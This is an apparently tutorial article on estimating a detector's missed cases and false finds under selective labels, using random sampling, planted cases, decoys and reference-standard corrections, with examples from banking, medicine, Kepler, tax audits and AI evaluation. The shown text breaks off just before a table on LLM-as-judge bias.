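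In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes meeting the problem while working for a lender. Repayment records showed whether the AI system was right when it would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but no such records existed for loans that the system would have approved and the officer had refused, because those loans were never made. The system's performance could lie anywhere in a range, whose width depended on how many refused applicants it would have accepted.

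Lakkaraju and colleagues' answer, which they call contraction, relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others. An evaluator takes the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and has the model remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The evaluator then compares the rate at which the remaining defendants reoffended or failed to appear with the rate for those the stricter judge released. This makes good use of existing records, but it can't test the model on defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained.

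More recent work states explicitly what cannot be determined from the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who have information the algorithm lacks, and derives a range of possible values, rather than a single value, for certain measures of error. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does something similar for the risk of very bad outcomes, and identifies where collecting more outcomes would make the estimates more precise.

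Selective labels can cause worse problems than exaggerated performance. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All the training patients had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart and its arteries, and the models learned to predict which of them would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

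Among patients who had the invasive test, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients whose doctors had ordered neither that test nor a stress test, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events in the next 30 days. This is worse than guessing, so patients ranked as low-risk tended to have more of these events than patients ranked as high-risk.

This happens because a patient with a normal ECG gets an invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually sick, and a model trained on them can learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign. In one of Schubert and colleagues' simulations, this selection multiplies the odds of a disease invisible on the ECG by six among tested patients with the most normal readings. It cuts those odds to about a fifth among untested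 patients with the same readings, and doesn't change them for patients with the most abnormal readings.

Cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, so some of the drop in the real data may come from changing the outcome as well as the patients. But the scores among the untested patients follow the pattern the explanation predicts. Models trained only on types of heart attack that usually show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't, scored 0.310.

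A bank's model could go wrong in the same way if staff investigate quiet-looking accounts mainly after a tip-off. It would also look good in testing, because the bank would test it on accounts that staff had investigated. But the bank can investigate accounts that nobody has suspected, whereas the lender in D'Amour's example could not observe whether a loan it never made would have been repaid.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

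The best-known demonstration of what such checking can reveal is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). It tested STAIRS, an IBM system that found documents by the words they contained. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, used in the defence of a large corporate lawsuit.

Two lawyers on the case wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the system ran the searches. The lawyers read the retrieved documents, marked each as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met this standard.

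Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size from the whole collection would have contained too few of them to give a reliable estimate. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own search results.

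Across the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated results, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The worst found 2.8%, and only one exceeded 75%. These figures are maximums, because the parts of the collection that Blair and Maron didn't sample may have contained more relevant documents.

About 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, so they could reasonably think the system was working well, and there was nothing in those documents to indicate that others were missing. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves didn't clearly help. In a small test on five of the requests, they found an average of 15.2% of the relevant documents, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

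### Sampling the accounts that neither system flagged

At the invented bank, 96,769 accounts were flagged by neither system. Investigators open a random 2,000 of them and find 9 true cases, which is almost exactly what chance would lead one to expect. Scaling up gives:

missed cases = 96,769 × 9 / 2,000 = 435

AI sensitivity = 500 / (561 + 435) = 50%

The real figures are 439 and 50%. The investigators need the scaling because if they only added the 9 cases to the 561 they already had, they would calculate a sensitivity of 500 / 570, or 88%, which is again inflated by verification bias.

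Nine is a small count, so the margin of error is wide. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval is safer here than the Wilson interval, which is slightly less cautious. It runs from about 200 to 830 missed cases, which puts the AI system's sensitivity between 36% and 66%. The old rules' sensitivity is 23% (range 17% to 30%). These ranges overstate the doubt about which system is better, because both sensitivities share the same unknown denominator, and the AI system found 2.17 times as many cases as the old rules whatever the total is.

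The interval is wide, but before the sample the total could have been anything from 561 to 97,330. The sample is also the bank's only direct evidence about the cases that both systems miss. About eight of the nine would be hard cases, so the investigators could see that the missed cases do not resemble the ones already found.

Judges should not know which accounts come from the unflagged group, since someone who expects to find nothing may not look hard. If the checks miss true cases in the sample, the estimate of how many cases the system missed will be too low.

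### Why the number of missed cases matters most

The precision of the estimate depends far more on how many missed cases turn up than on how many items the investigators check. More than nine in ten random samples of 2,000 accounts from this bank would contain between 4 and 14 missed cases, and the result changes considerably over that range:

| True cases in the sample | Estimated missed cases | Estimated AI sensitivity |
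|---|---|---|
| 4 | 194 | 66% |
| 9 | 435 | 50% |
| 14 | 677 | 40% |

Cronin and Vickers found published results that depended on even fewer cases. In a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The researchers reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias, because none of the examined women with a negative test had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected sensitivity would have fallen to 70%. By contrast, a study of a heart scan included 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. With 25 or 40 missed cases instead, the sensitivity would have been 68% or 62%.

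Some true cases may remain even if random checks of the unflagged items find none. If a share *r* of the unflagged items are true cases, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 / *n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the bank had checked 2,000 unflagged accounts at random and found no true cases, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.15% of the unflagged accounts were true cases. That would still allow up to 145 missed cases and an AI sensitivity as low as 71%. To show that the two systems together catch at least 90% of the true cases, the bank would need to check about 4,700 unflagged accounts and find none.

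The number of unflagged items investigators must check rises steeply as true cases become rarer. The next table shows how many they must check, on average, to find nine missed cases. These averages apply if the two systems keep the same sensitivity and specificity, their errors overlap as before, and the collection is large enough to contain nine missed cases.

| Prevalence | Missed cases among unflagged items | Checks needed to find nine |
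|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 21 | 190 |
| 1% | 1 in 220 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 22,000 | 200,000 |

If each check takes an hour, one investigator would need roughly a year to complete the second row and a century to complete the last. A narrower interval requires even more checks. To estimate the number of missed cases to within 20% at a prevalence of 1%, the bank would need to find about 96 of them, which means checking about 21,000 accounts.

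### Sampling by score

If the detector gives every item a score, investigators can make better use of their time by sampling more heavily from the unflagged items just below the threshold. These are usually more likely to be true cases than items near the bottom. Investigators must then weight each true case they find by the number of items it represents.

Suppose the bank ranks the 96,769 accounts by the AI system's score, and the top 10,000 contain 239 of the 439 missed cases. Investigators review 700 accounts from the top group and find 17 missed cases, then review 1,300 of the remaining 86,769 and find 3.

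missed cases = 17 × 10,000 / 700 + 3 × 86,769 / 1,300 = 243 + 200 = 443

Without the weights, 20 finds in 2,000 checks would suggest 968 missed cases, more than twice the true number.

The same 2,000 checks found 20 cases instead of 9, but the estimate is only slightly more precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, falls from about 145 cases to 129. Opening about 500 more accounts at random would have reduced it by the same amount. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three cases in the lower group, each of which represents 67 accounts.

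The gain would be much larger if the score ranked the missed cases well. If 390 of the 439 were in the top 10,000, with 1,000 checks in each group, the standard error would be about 89. A simple random sample would need around 5,300 checks to match that. But an evaluator can't count on such a good ranking, because the cases a detector misses are often the ones it scores badly.

For the same reason, every unflagged item needs some chance of selection. If the investigators sampled only the top 10,000, they could not detect the 200 missed cases ranked lower, and even a perfect estimate for the top group would put the AI system's sensitivity at 500 / (561 + 239), or 63%. Blair and Maron's figures were also maximums because they sampled only the parts of the collection that looked promising.

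### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done this kind of sampling for years. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample, drawn separately from groups of taxpayers with different incomes and circumstances. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

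*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, compared with about 792,000 targeted audits in 2014 alone. The researchers still train and evaluate their machine-learning models on the random audits, because the IRS already had a reason to suspect the returns it targeted.

The IRS now uses AI to choose its research audits too. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, describes models that score each return for the risk and likely size of an error. The IRS draws two samples. In the first, of 1,500 returns a year, every return has a chance of selection, so the results can represent taxpayers in general. The second contains 2,500 returns likely to produce a large change in tax. This second sample should catch more underpaid tax, but it can't by itself show how much goes undetected among returns that the models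 score as low-risk.

Checking people who have given no cause for suspicion is expensive, and the programme has shrunk. It audited about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year but only about 4,000 for 2021. According to GAO, the number of returns in the programme that claim one tax credit for lower earners has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. Examiners also miss some under-reporting by individuals, and allowing for this raises the estimate of the tax lost to it from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

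The results also arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. It told GAO that the next publication was due in summer 2026, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported in November that the update was late.

To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring ways to combine random audits with targeted ones. The targeted audits would supply many more cases, but analysts would have to correct for the reasons the agency chose them, and some of those reasons may not be on record. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) instead looks for ways to select audits that both collect unpaid tax and let analysts estimate the total amount unpaid.

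## Planting known cases and decoys

When true cases are rare, an evaluator who samples unflagged items may have to check thousands of them to find any. Planting often takes less work. The evaluator adds some true cases to the collection and counts how many the detector flags.

### How planting works

1. Create a set of true cases, or copy old ones, and keep a private record of them.
2. Add them to the real data as early in the process as possible, so that every later step has a chance to lose them.
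3. Run the detector as usual. If people review its output, don't tell them which cases are planted.
4. Take the share of planted cases that the detector recovers as its sensitivity.
5. Remove the planted cases from the results and divide the number of real finds by that share.

Suppose testers at the invented bank create 200 fake laundering accounts, 80 easy to spot and 120 hard, the same mix as among the real ones. The AI system flags 64 of the easy accounts and 36 of the hard ones, or 100 of the 200, so its estimated sensitivity is 50%. It also found 500 real laundering accounts, and dividing 500 by 0.5 gives an estimate of 1,000, which is the correct total.

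The 95% interval for the sensitivity is 43% to 57%, so the total is probably between 880 and 1,160. Opening 2,000 unflagged accounts at random gave a much wider range, about 760 to 1,390.

The catch is that the testers needed to know the right mix of easy and hard cases, and no real bank knows this. Other mixes give other answers:

| Planted accounts | Flagged by AI | AI sensitivity | Total implied by AI's finds | Total implied by old rules' finds |
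|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 160 | 80% | 625 | 460 |
| 100 easy, 100 hard | 110 | 55% | 909 | 836 |
| 80 easy, 120 hard (true mix) | 100 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 hard | 60 | 30% | 1,667 | 4,600 |

If the testers plant only easy cases, the interval for the total is about 590 to 680, which excludes the true figure. Planting more easy cases would narrow the interval around the wrong total.

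A second detector can reveal the mistake. When only easy cases are planted, the AI system's finds imply 625 true cases and the old rules' finds imply 460, though both figures estimate the same total. The 460 must be too low, because the two systems have together already found 561.

The testers can avoid guessing the mix if investigators are able to sort the real finds into easy and hard. The AI system's 500 finds include 320 easy cases and 180 hard ones, and dividing each number by the sensitivity for that kind of case gives the right total:

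320 / 0.8 + 180 / 0.3 = 400 + 600 = 1,000

This works for any planted mix that includes enough of both kinds, as long as the planted hard cases are about as hard as the real ones. It can't account for a type of laundering that the AI system never flags, because there are no finds of that type to scale up.

### Simulated planets in Kepler data

Astronomers have used planting for years to work out how common planets are. NASA's Kepler telescope monitored about 200,000 stars over four years for the small, regular dips in brightness that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) explains that astronomers can use the number of planets Kepler found to work out how common planets are only if they know what share of planets its software detects.

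*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the software used for the final Kepler catalogue detects planets. The team added one simulated planet to the pixel data of each of 146,295 stars and ran the software, which recovered 45,281 of the planets, or 31%.

The researchers deliberately made many of the planted signals too weak to detect, to see where detection begins to fail. The software recovered 90% to 95% of the strong signals. Dividing the catalogue's 4,034 planet candidates by the overall recovery rate of 31% would therefore be wrong.

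The simulated planets also had different orbits from the real ones. In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) explain that most planets Kepler observes have short orbits, but they spread the simulated ones evenly across orbital periods of up to 500 days. This gave them enough long-period planets, which are the hardest to find, to measure the search's sensitivity to them. Astronomers then correct the number of candidates in each range of period and size by the share of simulated planets recovered in that range, just as the bank can correct its easy and hard finds separately.

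Sensitivity also depended on the star. For strong signals, it levelled off at about 97% around quiet stars and 90% around stars whose brightness varied more. Sensitivity also changed between versions of the software, so Christiansen and colleagues insist that each catalogue needs its own planting test. An AI system should likewise get a new planting test whenever its developer updates the model.

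Planting many cases is easiest when software makes all the judgments. In Kepler's early years, people decided by eye which signals looked like planets, but later a program called the Robovetter did. Christiansen and colleagues call this change the most important step towards measuring the sensitivity of the whole process, because the program could classify thousands of simulated signals in exactly the way it classified real ones. A bank can't test its investigators on thousands of planted accounts, but it can add a few to their normal queue.

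### Planted vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used planted cases to score the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software containing 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them, or 86%. DARPA originally gave the number planted as 70, which would have made the share 77%, so evaluators should check their count of known cases even when they planted the cases themselves.

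The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and in *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25. The software almost certainly contained more real vulnerabilities than the estimate of about 29 obtained by dividing 25 by 86%, because the planted ones were probably easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer three times, for up to six hours per test program each time, and it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The organisers had intended some of these to be easy, to test whether the systems could repair vulnerabilities and recognise duplicates. Real vulnerabilities that a fuzzer can find in six hours are less likely to survive in this software, because the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. However, the organisers added some of the projects for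 the competition.

The AI systems found 22 of the 29 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, but for 15 of those 22, the organisers had helped by telling them which code had just changed. These changes were at most about 1,400 lines long, while a real vulnerability could be anywhere in a project with millions of lines. Some planted backdoors also contained the text "flag", a convention from hacking contests that could reveal them.

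The organisers wrote new vulnerabilities because the AI models might have seen published ones during training. Evaluators of any AI system can avoid this problem by inventing cases, but invented cases may look artificial, whereas old ones are realistic. The 25 real finds show that the systems could do more than recognise vulnerabilities the organisers had written.

Some failures had little to do with detection. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why two of the leading systems stalled partway through. The recovered share counts such failures as misses, which is appropriate if they would also happen in real use.

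### Errors inserted into published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that checks AI research papers for mistakes. It looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading venues.

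To estimate precision, the researchers checked all 316 mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Some of the false alarms came from converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign and the system flagged the resulting formula. The researchers drew the 60 papers at random from those in which the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may differ in other papers.

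To estimate recall, the researchers took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and inserted six mistakes into every copy. The system found 60.0% of these 90 mistakes on average over three runs:

| Type of inserted mistake | Recall |
|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier test with a similar result. Liu and Shah inserted one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors.

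Bianchi and colleagues do not combine their two figures, but doing so gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper contains:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate is probably too low, because the mistakes left in published papers, which authors and reviewers missed, are likely to be harder to spot than freshly inserted ones. If the system's recall on real mistakes were 40%, the average would be 9.7 mistakes per paper.

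The study also reports that flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. This rise shows a decline in quality only if the system checks old and new papers equally well, and five test papers are too few to establish that.

### How many cases to plant in one place

Planted cases should also occur as densely as real ones. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into source code files. They then asked five models, including the one that inserted the vulnerabilities, to list every vulnerability type in each file.

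 Recall on files written in C fell steeply as the number of vulnerabilities rose:

| Vulnerabilities per C file | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 52.7% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 29.6% |

Suppose an evaluator plants one vulnerability per file, measures a recall of 94.4%, and then runs Llama on 1,000 real files that each contain nine. The model would find about 4,180 of the 9,000 vulnerabilities. If the evaluator estimated the total by dividing that count by 0.944, the result would be about 4,420, less than half the true number.

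The size of the effect is uncertain. If the inserting model sometimes left out a few of the nine vulnerabilities, part of the measured fall in recall comes from faulty planting. On Python files, Llama's recall rose from 51.1% with one vulnerability to 59.4% with nine, so adding vulnerabilities doesn't always reduce recall. The paper's Python results for another model, Mistral, are identical to its C results, which looks like a copying error. All five models are old, and newer ones may do better.

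Planted cases can also hide one another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one test program contained six planted vulnerabilities, four that made it hang and two that made it run out of memory. Zhang and colleagues found that once a fuzzer had triggered one of the hangs, it kept triggering the same one and could not reach some of the others. Different hangs also looked so alike that the systems merged them as duplicates.

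Kepler's software has a similar weakness, because it removes the data around each signal it finds and so has less data to search for the next. Christiansen and colleagues therefore expected to recover fewer planets from parts of the camera that produce many spurious signals. They found no significant drop, mainly because most of the simulated planets had shorter periods than the spurious signals, so the software found the planets first.

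At the bank, 200 planted accounts would raise the number of true cases by a fifth. If investigators review only a fixed number of top-scoring accounts, the planted ones would push some real ones out of the queue. Planting a few at a time over several months would reduce this problem.

### Decoys and false finds

Evaluators can also plant decoys, items that cannot be true cases, to estimate how many of a detector's finds are false. Decoys are most useful where experts can't check a sample of the finds. Most of Kepler's planet candidates, for example, are too small and orbit stars too faint for astronomers to confirm them directly.

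Thompson and colleagues made decoys from Kepler's own data. They turned the brightness records upside down, so that dips became bumps, and they rearranged the years of data, so that a planet's regular dips no longer lined up. Any planet the software found in the altered data had to be a false alarm. After the researchers removed signals from known planets and certain kinds of star, 28,735 false signals remained. The Robovetter accepted 119 of them (0.4%) as planets.

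Even such a low rate can leave many false candidates in part of a catalogue if noise produces far more signals than planets do. Among weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, Thompson and colleagues estimate that only 50.5% of the candidates are not noise. In the same range, the Robovetter accepted 76.7% of the simulated planets that reached it. Evaluators can combine these figures to estimate that, for every 100 candidates in this range, about 100 × 0.505 / 0.767 = 66 real signals reached the Robovetter. Astronomers must then allow for planets that the search software missed earlier.

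Decoys need to resemble real false alarms, just as planted cases need to resemble genuine ones. The upside-down data reproduced a cluster of false signals with periods of about a year, caused by the spacecraft's orbit, but little of a broader excess at long periods. The rearranged data reproduced the broader excess better and the cluster less well, so the team used both.

*A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) notes that the team also used these decoys to set the Robovetter's thresholds. Measuring its error rate on the same decoys may therefore give too low a figure. Thompson and colleagues mention two more sets of rearranged data that arrived too late for their analysis, and these would provide a fairer test.

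A handful of decoys is too few to estimate an error rate precisely. The AI Cyber Challenge included five false vulnerability reports, and the winning team's system accepted two of them as genuine. The 95% interval for its error rate on such reports is 12% to 77%.

### Entrapment in protein identification

Biologists routinely use decoys to estimate error rates when they identify proteins. A mass spectrometer measures fragments of peptides, which are short pieces of proteins, and software matches each measurement to a database of known peptides. In target-decoy search, the database also includes a shuffled or reversed version of every real peptide. When the software makes a wrong match, it should be equally likely to pick a real peptide or a decoy, so the number of decoy matches estimates the number of wrong matches to real peptides. If 1,000 matches to real peptides and 10 matches to decoys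 score above a threshold, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably wrong.

Software that identifies peptides uses decoys, which are false peptides, to control its false discovery rate, the average share of reported finds that are false. But many programs also use decoys to train the model that ranks the matches, which can make the stated rate too low. An outside evaluator therefore needs a second set of false peptides that the software can't distinguish from real ones. In this check, called an entrapment test, the false peptides often come from a species that is not in the sample.

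Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, show that evaluators often misread the results. Let *T* here be the number of reported peptides from the original database, *E* the number from the entrapment set, and *r* the size of the entrapment set relative to the original database. Two estimates of the share of false finds are:

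lower bound = *E* / (*T* + *E*)

upper bound = *E* (1 + 1/*r*) / (*T* + *E*)

The lower bound counts only wrong matches to entrapment peptides. The upper bound also allows for wrong matches to original peptides, which can't be identified directly. Suppose the two sets are equally large and the software reports 980 original peptides and 20 entrapment peptides. The lower bound is 2% and the upper bound is 4%. If the software reports a false discovery rate of 1%, the test is evidence that the software understates its errors. If it reports 5%, the test supports that figure, and if it reports 3%, the test is inconclusive.

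Many researchers had used the lower bound to argue that their software was accurate. As *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* points out, a lower bound can show that a program makes too many errors, but not that it keeps them under control. Of 17 published analyses that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three had used entrapment correctly.

Wen and colleagues then tested DIA-NN, Spectronaut and EncyclopeDIA, three popular programs for analysing data from a newer way of running the instrument. None consistently kept errors within its stated rate when identifying peptides, and the problem was worse for whole proteins and for single-cell data. Programs for the older method generally kept errors within their stated rates.

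A claim that one program found more than another depends on both programs' error rates being accurate. If two programs both report a 1% error rate but one has a true rate of 5%, that program will report more finds partly because it accepts weaker evidence. Researchers who compare the two counts would then mistake its extra errors for better performance.

### Decoys for claimed error patterns

Decoys can also test claims about where a language model goes wrong. An auditor who looks at dozens of properties of the test questions, such as length or topic, will probably find one that seems to be linked to errors purely by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduce a procedure called JANUS to guard against this:

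1. List the properties to test before looking at the errors, and split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.
3. Make decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions, and calculate the same difference for each decoy.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false patterns is no more than 10%.
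5. Confirm a pattern only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

If *R* of *L* real properties and *D* of *K* decoys pass the threshold, the estimated share of false patterns is (*L* / *K*) × *D* / *R*. For example, if 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10 / 200) × 4 / 6, or about 3%.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to look up codes in linked tables. They had deliberately made some questions require more lookups. The model got 65% of those wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the longer lookups. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks.

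In simulations without any real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for a standard statistical correction followed by the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the highest rate by more than half. The standard correction also confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS in the lookup test, so decoys had no clear advantage here.

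Finally, the researchers planted a real pattern in simulated data to measure JANUS's sensitivity. When a property raised the error rate by 10 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in less than 4% of simulations. It confirmed the property about 80% of the time only when the difference reached about 36 points, or 46 with the settings for one of the benchmarks. The model's errors on the public benchmarks could therefore follow sizable patterns that JANUS was unlikely to confirm.

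## Correcting for a reference standard that makes mistakes

In the example so far, the invented bank's investigators have judged every account correctly. Real investigators clear some launderers and report some innocent customers, and these mistakes can distort a comparison between two systems even when the investigators treat both systems alike.

### How a better detector can look worse

If the reference standard misses true cases, a detector that finds them gets marked down for it. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, give a hypothetical example with 200 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The established test, which serves as the reference standard, detects 80 of the 100. A new test detects 95. Neither test ever gives a false alarm, but researchers who score the new test against the old one see this:

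| | Old test positive | Old test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| New test negative | 4 | 101 | 105 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 19 people whom only the new test detects count as false alarms, so the new test's specificity appears to be 101 / 120, or 84%, when it is really 100%. An exact copy of the old test would score 100% on every measure, even though it misses 20 cases and the new test misses only 5.

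The usual reference standard for melioidosis, a tropical bacterial infection, is culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. Measured against culture, a blood test called an ELISA had a specificity of only 73%, and researchers discarded it. When Lim and colleagues used models that did not assume culture was perfect, they estimated that culture detects only about 62% of cases and that the ELISA's specificity is about 95%.

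If evaluators know how often the reference standard errs, they can correct for its errors. In the hypothetical example, 80 positive results from a reference test with 80% sensitivity imply 100 sick people, so 20 of the 120 people with negative results must be sick. If the new test detects 95% of those 20, as it does of the others, it will flag 19 of them, which accounts for every apparent false alarm. This calculation assumes conditional independence. If the new test tended to miss the same people as the reference test, it would flag fewer than 19 of the 20, and some of the apparent false alarms would be real. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two published formulas for this kind of correction.

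### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose the bank's investigators recognise 80% of true cases and clear 95% of innocent accounts. They check every alert from both systems, with these results on average:

| | True cases confirmed | Innocent accounts confirmed | All confirmed | Apparent precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 184 of 230 | 103.5 of 2,070 | 287.5 | 12.5% | 10% |
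| AI system | 400 of 500 | 37.5 of 750 | 437.5 | 35% | 40% |

The AI system now seems to find 1.52 times as many cases as the old rules, but the true ratio is 2.17. The investigators apply the same standards to both systems, but the old rules flag nearly three times as many innocent accounts, so the investigators wrongly confirm more of them. As a result, 36% of the old rules' confirmed finds are innocent customers, compared with 9% of the AI system's.

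Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to derive it. Confirmed items are either true cases that the investigators recognised or innocent ones that they got wrong, so:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity and specificity here belong to the investigators, not to the systems that raised the alerts. Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

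apparent share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the AI system, the corrected share of alerts that are true cases is (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%. For the old rules, it is 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%. Multiplying these shares by the number of alerts gives 500 and 230 true cases, a ratio of 2.17 again.

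According to the equations, these investigators' errors make apparent precision too high for any system whose true precision is below 20% and too low for any system above 20%. This is why the two systems looked more alike than they are.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that confirms innocent accounts as often as true cases. When *J* is 0, the results contain no information about the true share. Dividing by a small *J* greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

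### How well the error rates need to be known

The bank can't look up its investigators' error rates. It could estimate their sensitivity by giving them planted laundering accounts, and their specificity by giving them accounts it knows to be innocent. These estimates add uncertainty of their own, as Edwards and colleagues' variance formula shows:

variance = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*r*] / *J*²

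Here *a* is the apparent share among *n* checked items, *p* is the corrected share, and *Se* and *Sp* are the investigators' sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m* known true cases and *r* known innocent items. With 100 of each, the 95% interval for precision is about 34% to 46% for the AI system and about 4% to 16% for the old rules. Most of the uncertainty in the old rules' precision comes from the specificity term, because (1 − *p*)² is close to 1 when true cases are scarce.

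An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how serious this can be. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with any prevalence from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had estimated from just 32 people without HIV.

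The formula can return a negative share. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the verdicts of a language model that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the model's specificity was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative result means that the error rates are wrong for these items or that the sample is too small, and rounding it up to zero would hide the problem.

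### When the investigators are easier on one system

Suppose the investigators are not blinded and trust the AI system's alerts more, so their specificity on those alerts falls to 85%. They confirm 112.5 innocent accounts along with the 400 true cases, and the AI system's apparent precision rises to 41%. If the bank still assumes a specificity of 95%, the correction gives (0.41 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 48%, but the true precision is 40%. The bank would credit the AI system with 600 true cases instead of 500. With the correct specificity of 85%, the formula gives (0.41 − 0.15) / 0.65 = 40%.

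Medical researchers call a version of this problem diagnostic review bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, people who know that a test was positive may search harder for evidence of disease during the reference check.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in which the judge was itself a language model. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged whether each response was correct. The true and estimated differences in accuracy were as follows:

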